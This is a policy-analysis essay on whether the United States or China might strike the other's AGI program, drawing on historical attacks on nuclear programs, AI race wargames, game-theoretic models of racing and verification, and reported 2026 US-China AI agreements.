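*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) lists the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. (Sarah Kreps also argues that faster AGI development would be safer.) Fuhrmann's later *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

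Most of these attacks took place during wars that began for other reasons. In the Second World War the Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, which they considered the main chokepoint of Germany's bomb program. A British commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to move the heavy water out by ferry in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s. Outside such wars, Fuhrmann finds only a handful of attacks.

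Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or consider attacking it, if the two had fought before, if the other country was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. They estimated an effect of 2.845 for past fighting (standard error 1.006), which would be unlikely to arise by chance. In 2020 another team reran their code on the same data and got the same figures. This confirms the calculation, but not the judgments behind the data, such as when a government's interest in an attack counts as serious.

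These conditions fit an American attack on a Chinese AGI project better than a Chinese attack on an American one. The two countries fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and their foreign policies conflict, but only China is an autocracy. In every attack Fuhrmann lists on a country without nuclear weapons, the target was undemocratic. He thinks other states worry less about a democracy's bomb because courts and legislatures restrain its leaders. But states have also considered attacking democracies. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984.

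The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. But such concerns did help prevent some attacks. India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because its officials expected international condemnation, and Fuhrmann writes that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because of the military consequences. Perhaps the prospect of serious consequences doesn't stop a frightened government from planning an attack but does sometimes stop it from carrying one out.

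Governments that planned an attack often looked for a partner, as the cases in Fuhrmann's survey show.

| Planner and target | Partner it approached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States, against China (1963–64) | Soviet Union | The Soviets refused, and no attack followed |
| Soviet Union, against South Africa (1970s) | United States | Washington did not respond positively, and no attack followed |
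| Israel, against Iraq (1977) | Iran | Iran was not interested, and Israel attacked alone in 1981 |
| Libya, against Israel (after 1981) | Iraq and the Soviet Union | Neither showed much interest, and no attack followed |
| India, against Pakistan (1980s) | Israel | Indira Gandhi approved a plan, then India called it off |
| Israel, against Syria (2007) | United States | President Bush declined, and Israel attacked alone |

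States that asked a partner to help stop a rival's weapons program usually gave up if the partner refused. Israel went ahead anyway, but both times it faced a single unfinished or newly built reactor in a country without nuclear weapons. If China wanted a partner against an American AGI program, it would presumably ask Russia, which Delaney thinks has more reason than China to commit sabotage.

### Washington and the Chinese bomb

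In the closest precedent for the American and Chinese case, the United States was the one that feared its rival's weapon. Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstructed the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. An adviser recalled that President John F. Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy wanted to be ready to act unless China agreed to stop.

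That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China, ranging from diplomatic pressure and sabotage to a blockade, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, considered open force unrealistic. China might break any promise it made under pressure, and a unilateral attack could lead to retaliation and escalation. He thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the result was a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender on the issue.

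In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. The Soviet Union had quarreled with China and stopped helping it build a bomb, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. He played down the quarrel and predicted that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. Burr and Richelson think he also feared that a leak about such talks would hurt the Soviet Union's standing among communist countries.

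In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the security chief and son of Taiwan's leader, offered commandos. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a site as distant as Baotou without the Chinese shooting down their planes. He had approved the exile landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba and did not want another operation based on hope. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air attacks in December, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

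In October 1963, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished the first detailed study of whether a Chinese bomb would be as bad as Kennedy feared. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia. American nuclear forces could reach China, but China could not reach the United States, so Chinese leaders would have strong reasons to be careful. He expected them to want one mainly to deter an attack on China.

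In April 1964 Johnson assessed an attack on China's nuclear sites. He thought American bombers would need too many flights, and that a 100-man team from Taiwan could badly damage a site but not completely destroy it. The United States might not know where all the sites were. China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and would probably rebuild underground with better air defenses. He estimated that an attack would gain perhaps four or five years, which is less than the nine years a victory had to last to be worth a war in the invented example from the discussion of acting early.

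On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test its bomb rather than attack without provocation or partners, and the president agreed the same day. They still wanted to ask the Soviet Union about joint action. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who assumed China would get the bomb and said it had no importance for the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

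The president had several reasons to wait, and the documents don't show which mattered most. He was running for election as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to avoid a war with China over either Vietnam or the bomb. Robert Johnson's studies had made the danger look tolerable, though it is unclear how much of them the president read. The Soviet refusal removed the option the military had considered most promising, and Washington might have chosen differently if Moscow had agreed.

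Bundy later described the episode as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but Burr and Richelson show that the government drew up attack plans and set up a planning group with Taiwan. This doesn't establish that Kennedy would have ordered an attack. Chinese plans to attack American data centers would be similarly hard to interpret.

American intelligence was also wrong about important parts of the program. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China used highly enriched uranium, which its plant at Lanzhou began producing in January 1964, when American officials thought the plant was still unfinished. A raid on Baotou alone would have missed the Lanzhou plant. In late August the analysts saw a test tower in satellite photographs but still predicted no test before the end of the year, because they thought China lacked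 the material for a bomb. China tested its bomb about seven weeks later.

Kennedy's worst fears did not come true. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and did not use its bomb to attack its neighbors, and within a decade President Nixon was improving relations with it. Some American officials continued to overestimate China's capabilities. In 1965 the US Navy believed China was only a few years from firing missiles from submarines, and navy officials proposed sinking the first such submarine on its maiden voyage. China did not test-launch a missile from a submarine until the early 1980s.

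This case gives reason for optimism about how governments behave when they take time to study a threat. But Robert Johnson's argument for waiting depended on American superiority, which a Chinese bomb could not take away for many years. A Chinese planner who expected AGI to give the United States a decisive advantage could not use that argument, and could justify waiting only by trusting, as Fearon does, that China's nuclear deterrent would survive.

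### The Soviet threats of 1969

By 1969 the Soviet Union was considering an attack on China, which already had nuclear weapons. In March, Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River. Burr and Richelson write that in August Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces. A Soviet diplomat in Washington also asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites.

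In 1969, the Soviet Union threatened to strike China's nuclear facilities but never did. Fuhrmann believes the Soviets seriously considered it, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether they meant the threat. China agreed to border talks that autumn, so Moscow may have gained something from the threat alone. Five years earlier, its ambassador had called the Chinese bomb unimportant. China's weapons had improved since then, but the Soviets also had more reason to fear them because the two countries were now shooting at each other. This suggests that a rival's tolerance of an AGI program could change quickly in a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan.

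The 1969 case also shows that a small nuclear arsenal doesn't stop a stronger neighbor from considering an attack, though the arsenal may have helped prevent the attack. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, although Israel had nuclear weapons. The missiles came nowhere near the reactor. Iraq was already under heavy American bombing, so its decision was very different from starting a war with a nuclear power to stop its research.

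### Strikes and sabotage that went ahead

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, after an Iranian raid the year before had caused only minor damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust. Analysts still dispute whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq responded by turning to secret uranium enrichment. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, some survived because the Americans didn't know where they were, or even that they existed.

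In a September 2007 strike, Israel heavily damaged a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about the site. Few governments condemned the attack. President George W. Bush had earlier turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb the reactor. He later wrote that the mission would have been easy, but that attacking without warning or an announced justification would have caused "severe blowback".

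Iraq and Syria each depended on one main site, and neither was about to finish a bomb. Iran spread its work more widely. Fuhrmann named six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy to slow the program significantly. If each attack had an independent 80 percent chance of success, all six would succeed only about a quarter of the time.

The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010, before the plant was bombed. Outside experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel. The damage at first looked like ordinary breakdowns, so Iranian engineers lost time looking for faults in their own equipment. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium. The worm did not lead to open war, which supports the view that a deniable attack is less risky for the attacker than bombing.

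In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the nuclear program by a few months, but the Pentagon soon put the delay at up to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, which made it harder to know how much of the program had survived. By the spring of 2026 Israel and the United States were bombing Iran again, this time with wider aims than stopping its nuclear work.

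None of the countries Israel and the United States attacked in these cases could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The attackers could therefore strike again if the first attempt failed, as they did in Iran. China could not count on a second attempt against the United States, because the first might already have led to a war.

Delaying a rival's program by a few months or a couple of years may disappoint a government that wants to stop a bomb for good. The same delay could be worth much more in an AI race, because the attacker might use the time to catch up. States that attacked nuclear programs were usually not racing their targets to the same weapon, so their experience may understate how attractive a short delay would be to an AI rival.

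### When data centers came under attack

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged commercial data centers in the Gulf, including Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks disrupted the power supply, and customers lost access to some cloud services. They confirmed that a state can disable large computing sites with drones that cost far less than the buildings. They also made such strikes harder to dismiss as unthinkable.

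But Iran was already at war, and these sites mainly served ordinary businesses and governments. Damaging them put pressure on the United States and its Gulf partners, but it would not have stopped anyone from building AGI, because companies train their most advanced models mostly elsewhere. Attacking an American training site in peacetime would be a different decision, because the attacker would be starting a conflict with a nuclear power.

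### Rehearsing the decision in games

History has no example of a race to AGI, so some researchers have turned to games. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) reports about 30 runs of an earlier version.

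Four teams play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. A typical session had 8 to 12 players, and most sessions included at least a few people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among technologies. It can keep these choices secret. The teams choose without seeing one another's choices, and a facilitator then works out what happens, often with dice.

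The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which is close to AGI. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to keep it from reaching that technology. The sides were usually the American government and its companies against the Chinese government and its companies. In one example, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is close to reaching it, and they launch a joint cyber operation to stop or steal the work. Players turned to hacking more readily than to armed force, and seemed to think hacking broke fewer rules. In a few games, someone used nuclear weapons.

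Gruetzemacher and colleagues say running the game has made them considerably more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They think the side that is behind will probably feel justified in attacking, because it has no assurance of keeping its independence if it loses the race. When American companies in the game raced each other and neglected safety, the players representing China sometimes attacked because they also feared an accident.

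In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one team usually broke the agreement. No team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game and many players knew the risks.

Much of this comes from the game's rules. A team can win by accumulating power, and the game usually ends when somebody reaches the most advanced AI, so players have no later years in which to rebuild trust or suffer for a broken promise. After a treaty, the facilitator secretly asks each team whether it will comply or try to defect, which reminds players that they can cheat. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality. That leaves less time for the patient study that helped keep the United States from attacking China in 1964.

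The evidence about the games is limited in other ways. The three facilitators helped design the game and also wrote about the results. They filled out reports on only 17 of the 43 sessions and don't say in how many games the trailing side attacked, so readers can't turn "quite a few" into a probability. Players from the United States and Europe usually found Western roles more comfortable than Chinese ones. They portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, but that shows only how they imagine China's leaders would act.

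The games are more useful for finding out how a race could go wrong than how often it would. Players frequently stole AI systems near the end, and a team that had led for hours could suddenly be level with its rival. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare this to Nazi Germany capturing the American bomb laboratories in 1944, and consider Stuxnet very modest by comparison. Such thefts led to negotiations in some games and to more attacks in others. A planner who had thought only about steady American progress might not have considered what either government would do after a theft.

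### How far the nuclear cases carry over

The nuclear record shows how governments acted when they risked war, but it may understate the likelihood of a strike on an AGI program in one respect and overstate it in another. Most countries that tried to build a bomb wanted to protect themselves or gain influence, and their enemies could tolerate the result because a few bombs can't disarm a country with a large arsenal. If Chinese leaders believed that AGI could disarm them, they would have more reason to attack than Kennedy had. But they would be attacking the homeland of a nuclear power much stronger than any country that was attacked to stop a weapons program in these cases.

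A bomb program needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and if that comes from a single reactor or enrichment plant, an attacker can set the program back by destroying one site. Intelligence Rising suggests that AI is less fragile, since interruptions to the chip supply slowed progress in the game but didn't stop it. But a crash program that put most of its computing power in a few places would be more like Osirak than Iran's dispersed program, at least until it had built backups.

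Frelinger and Mueller draw inspiration from the developments that stabilized the superpowers' nuclear rivalry, most of which came after both sides had the weapon. The cases of 1963 and 1981 concern the more nervous period when one state could still hope to keep the other from getting it. An announced AGI program would put both governments in that earlier position, and neither would have a test explosion to show that it was too late for prevention.

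## How a program could be made less threatening

A government that went ahead with an AGI program could still try to keep rivals from attacking the program. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to do this. The government could protect the program so that an attack would fail, threaten retaliation so that an attack would do the attacker more harm than good, or reassure and reward rivals so that they had less reason to attack. Protection and retaliation would be as useful to a government that planned to dominate others as to one that was afraid. Reassurance works only if the government does something that an expansionist state would probably refuse to do.

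### What a security-seeking state would accept

In the Bayesian example, the announcement left the rival 46 percent sure that the United States was expansionist. Suppose Washington then let outside inspectors into the program. A security-seeking state would lose some secrecy but could still do what it had planned, while an expansionist one would risk inspectors finding preparations for attack. If a security-seeking state would accept inspections with probability 0.5 and an expansionist one with probability 0.1, the figures used earlier for a costly signal, acceptance would lower the rival's belief to about 15 percent. If the rival still gave the program a 20 percent chance of producing a decisive advantage, the chance of facing an expansionist state with such an advantage would fall from about 9 percent to 3 percent, the same as before the announcement.

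If China asked for inspections and the United States refused, China's belief would rise from 46 to about 61 percent, even though half of all security-seeking states would also refuse. A public Chinese demand for inspections could therefore leave both governments worse off than if China had not asked.

The 0.1 chance that an expansionist government would accept inspectors depends on how hard acceptance is to undo. Such a government could admit inspectors in the early years, when there was little to see, and expel them before the system was finished. If that option raised the chance to 0.4, acceptance would lower the rival's belief that the government is expansionist only to 41 percent.

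| Step | What a rival would see | How easily the government could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower stated aims | Speeches, laws and budgets | In a day |
| Civilian leadership | Who runs the program and how much they publish | In weeks, by presidential order |
| Limits on computing power | Buildings, power use and chip purchases | In days if spare chips are at hand, otherwise in months or years |
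| Inspection | Whatever the inspectors may enter and measure | In a day, but the expulsion would be a warning |
| Shared benefits | The medicines, software repairs or models it receives | It could stop deliveries but not take back earlier ones |
| Joint project | Most of the work, from the inside | Easily for whoever holds the machines, though the partner would keep what it had learned |
| Conditional offer to stop | Idle data centers, if the rival accepts | In days, if the equipment stays in place |

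### What each step would cost

Declaring narrower aims is the easiest step, but the least convincing. If 90 percent of security-seeking states and 80 percent of expansionist ones would promise to use AGI only for defense, the promise would lower the rival's belief that the state is expansionist from 46 to 43 percent. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr suggests a more specific promise, a formal American doctrine of not attacking China's AI development. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. He also wants the United States to use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that it doesn't seem to be trying to subjugate others. China could judge that restraint over several years, but only if it knew what the United States could have done and chose not to do.

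Civilian leaders would make the program look more like Apollo than the Manhattan Project and would probably publish more, but they might also weaken security. Courts and legislatures restrain a democracy's leaders, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that such restraints would survive superintelligence. The company, project leader or agency that controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States too, and a coup would become far more likely. China would then have to trust whoever ended up in control, who might not be the civilians it had been dealing with.

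Limits on computing power would reduce what the program could do, whatever its aims. They would help with the commitment problem, because a later president who wanted to use the program aggressively would first have to expand it. But American companies would lose income if the limits covered them too, and the United States might lose its lead. Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, after three years the program could do what had once required eight times its limit.

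Sharing the results could reward China for leaving the program alone. China might doubt a promise to share later, as Gorbachev doubted Reagan's offer to share missile defense, so the sharing would probably have to begin before the program was finished. Medicines and software repairs would be fairly safe to give away. A copy of the model would be more valuable to China, but it could also help China attack.

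A joint project would go further. Katzke and Futerman mention a 2023 proposal for a multinational consortium that would develop AGI. Chinese scientists working inside such a project would know far more about its purpose than any visiting inspector. But they would also learn how to build the system, and the country that housed the computers could seize them. Dividing the computers between the two countries would reduce that danger, but it would leave each government with half a program, which it would have an incentive to finish alone.

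### Why inspection can be dangerous for the inspected

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why states sign so few arms treaties when weapons are so expensive. As Katzke and Futerman summarize their answer, an inspection has to show that a state is keeping the agreement without revealing so much that it endangers that state. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security tradeoff. States that can't find such an inspection may prefer to pay for an arms race.

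Suppose China would trust a limit on the American program only if inspectors had at least a 70 percent chance of catching a violation. Suppose also that the United States would refuse any inspection with more than a 10 percent chance of giving China what it needed to disable the program. A walk through the buildings might have a 40 percent chance of catching a violation and a 5 percent chance of giving China that information. Full access to the computers might raise these chances to 90 and 30 percent. China would reject the first inspection and the United States would reject the second, so they would have no agreement even though both wanted one.

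Even letting a rival's inspectors walk through an AI program's buildings could be risky. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that a cheap attack could disable a data center. If so, an inspector who memorized the location of the power transformers would have learned something useful to an attacker. An inspector with access to the computers might also see the program's methods or copy its model. Katzke and Futerman point out that satellite pictures avoid this tradeoff between openness and security, because the rival can take them without permission.

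To reduce the work of inspection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would agree on marks to distinguish military AI, such as watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety procedures. Companies might join because governments would pay more for certified products, or to keep access to large markets. Inspectors would check the marks and could leave most of the civilian economy alone. But a general model that a crash program was still training would have no settled military or civilian use for a mark to identify.

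### What verification could and couldn't detect

In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about verification because they expected to combine satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips, so that if one missed a violation, another would probably catch it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, still treated reliable verification as something the United States and China needed before they could cooperate. The two countries have announced no inspections of each other's AI data centers, so these methods remain untested where they would matter most.

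Satellites can show roughly how much computing a large data center does, but not what it is computing. Inspectors could use sales records to compare the chips a country has bought with the chips they can find. But if a country owned a million advanced chips, a 2 percent error in the count could leave out 20,000, which might be enough for a substantial secret project.

Inspectors could learn more from the chips themselves, which could report their location or record how much work they had done. A developer could also save records during training, and inspectors could repeat a small sample of the calculations to check whether the results matched. These methods would reveal less about the model than full access would. But the government under inspection would own the chips and could spend years learning to falsify their reports, and inspectors would learn nothing about chips missing from the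 inventory.

People who work on a program are the best source of information about its purpose. They could tell inspectors that a project described as medical research was really meant to find submarines. But they would risk prison, particularly if the program was secret, and inspectors might not know whether a government had sent them.

Even if all these methods worked, they could miss gains in training efficiency and work spread over many data centers, the two developments that worried Katzke and Futerman. An agency could also copy a finished model to computers that inspectors never visit, or give a legal model a new military task. Verification is therefore best suited to detecting a very large new training project, and a country that had already trained a powerful model would have less need for such a project.

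### Declaring a program or concealing it

Buildings, power use and chip purchases could give away a secret program. Katzke and Futerman add that China could watch the movements of researchers, and note that Soviet spies learned key information even from the Manhattan Project. Extreme secrecy could also hurt the work, because scientists might refuse to live under constant surveillance.

Secrecy would still help a lot while it lasted. China would have no announcement to respond to, no obvious target and less reason to start a program of its own. Washington could also use the time to protect its data centers.

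A rival would be more alarmed to discover a secret program than to hear one announced. If 80 percent of expansionist states would hide such a program, compared with 20 percent of security-seeking ones, discovering it would raise the rival's belief in expansionist aims from 30 to 63 percent, compared with 46 percent after the open announcement. The rival would also wonder what else the United States was hiding. If it found the program late, it would have little time to investigate before deciding whether to attack.

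Suppose the chance of an attack is 5 percent if the United States declares the program, 15 percent if China discovers a secret one, and zero if the program stays secret. Secrecy is then safer only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. If China has a 10 percent chance of discovering the program each year, the total chance of discovery is 27 percent after three years and 41 percent after five. On these invented figures, a government that expected to finish within three years might prefer secrecy, and one that needed longer should declare the program.

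A government could also announce that the program exists and keep its methods secret. If the United States did this, China would still have to estimate the program's progress, which is what it would most want to know before deciding whether to attack. The United States could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the total computing power it used and the results of some safety tests, neither of which would help anyone copy the model.

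### Whether both sides would stop if they could

A conditional offer to stop ("we will if you will") makes sense only if each country would keep its word once the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman think this is true of superintelligence, because a race could lead to war, to loss of control over the system, or to the end of democracy in the country that won. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but prefers to race if the other races. Their payoffs, with higher numbers for better results, are these:

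| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

(In the original table the 2 and the 0 are the other way round if one reads the row player's payoff first, as is usual. Holding back would then be best whatever the other side did, which contradicts the text.)

The table has two stable outcomes, both countries holding back and both racing, because in either case neither gains by changing course alone. If r is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect 10r from holding back and 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r, from racing. It does better by holding back if r is more than one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. Its main use might be to create some initial trust, which would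 grow as each side saw the other keep the agreement.

But the score of 0 for holding back alone seems too high. Katzke and Futerman assume that being at an adversary's mercy is the worst thing that can happen to a state, yet their table puts it only one point below a race. If it were scored −20, the United States would need to be 72 percent sure that China would hold back too. They could answer that a race might end in nuclear war or an uncontrolled superintelligence, which would be just as bad. If a race were also scored −20, any trust at all would be enough. The amount of trust each side needs therefore depends on how much worse it is to hold back alone than for both to race.

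Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a fearful state would reason. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers equally bad. So it builds the system, despite the danger to humanity. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10 percent would reverse the decision.

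Abraham and colleagues are less sure that the race is a trust dilemma. In their model each of two countries develops AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. By accelerating, a country gains

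g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If g is greater than c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off going slowly. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a conditional offer to stop would fail because each side would want to cheat. If c is greater than g, each country has reason to go slowly as long as it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma.

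The model also gives the amount of trust required. Accelerating always gains a country g, but it adds the cost c only if the other country would have gone slowly, since otherwise both suffer that cost anyway. Going slowly is therefore better if rc is greater than g, or

r > g/c

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, g is 2.4. If c is 4, each side has to be more than 60 percent sure of the other. If c is 1, no amount of trust is enough.

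Belief in a decisive advantage makes cooperation harder in this model. Abraham and colleagues assume that the country that comes second still benefits from AGI, but a country that expected to be dominated might put B at −10. Then g would rise to 6, and even a cost of 4 would leave the two countries in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman are right only if leaders who come to believe in the prize also learn to fear the race at least as much, and some may see only the prize. The model also gives both countries the same beliefs. If Washington thought the danger was small and Beijing thought it was large, Washington would race and Beijing would have to follow.

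Verification helps by raising r. It also raises x, because a country that notices cheating early can catch up. If x rose from 0.2 to 0.4, g would fall from 2.4 to 0.8, and with c at 4 each side would need only 20 percent confidence in the other.

In a longer version of the model, the countries invest year after year until AGI arrives. Each can punish the other for cheating by accelerating too, if it notices. This threat weakens as AGI seems nearer, because a cheater may win before the punishment matters. In the prisoner's dilemma with g = 2.4 and c = 1, suppose each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the ordinary yearly benefit of going slowly has to exceed that of accelerating by only about 0.16 for restraint to hold. At 50 percent, the difference has to be 1.4. Two governments that wanted an agreement would do better to negotiate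 it while AGI still seemed some years away.

Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war might be punishment enough for breaking the agreement. Relying on that threat would bring back MAIM's problem of deciding when a project has become dangerous enough to attack.

### Preparing to survive without winning

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, published by RAND in April 2026, doesn't depend on China's agreement. They think an all-out race would be seriously dangerous for the United States if both sides expected the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the country to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however AGI arrives and to leave later leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

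Rideout could reassure China by making a crash program unnecessary, since a country that expected to survive coming second to AGI would have less reason to start one. Spare transformers and better software security also add little to a country's ability to attack. Work on countering Chinese weapons would be harder to interpret, because a system that finds Chinese drones to protect an American base could also find them before an American attack.

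Mazarr's similar strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, adds a pledge not to attack China's AI development, better intelligence about it, and enough American investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He thinks the most likely dangers are smaller ones that threaten both countries, such as a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, and suggests that the two countries work together on those.

Resilience could make verification harder. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that no single attack can destroy it, but that would also make the industry very hard to inspect. The more a rival believes in decisive advantage, the less resilience reassures it. If Chinese leaders thought an American superintelligence would end their independence, they would most fear an American program that could survive any sabotage. Rideout is more convincing if AGI arrives gradually,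 as Mazarr expects, because China would then have time to become resilient too.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the United States and China have mostly agreed to talk. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry announced both as part of an eight-point consensus. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

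The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that it was unclear what kinds of incident the channel would cover or what information each side would share. When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they still had to settle the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Right after the September summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and would not be "putting on brakes", adding, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). These remarks leave little room for inspections or a conditional offer to stop.

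The Americans claimed more in November. Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

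According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as translated in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was a proposal about all AI, whereas Bessent described an agreement about military operations. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

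| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Views on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange by November | Risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Human control (November) | Both leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions | Xi urged joint work to keep AI under human control |
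| Rules (November) | "Joint guardrails" to follow | Xi called for more communication and coordination on security risks |

The differences may come only from how each government words its announcements. But The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reported that several informal deals between the United States and China collapsed that year because the two governments disagreed about what they had agreed to. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI. He may see guardrails between two countries as different, though he hasn't explained how.

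*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. An officer who approved a computer's list of targets in ten seconds would arguably count as "involved", and no foreign inspector would be there to see it. An expansionist government could accept the rule almost as easily as a frightened one, so American agreement would tell China little about American intentions. The rule also covers only how armed forces use AI, so it would not slow down an AGI program.

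Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials could see the effects of these restrictions at once, but the promised guardrails were not yet in place.

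The incident channel could be more useful than the November statements. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese data center, Washington could call Beijing before Beijing decided that it was under attack. But a state that had attacked deliberately could also call and claim it was an accident. To be believed, American officials would probably have to share records of what the system had done, from which China could also learn how the system worked and what it could break into.
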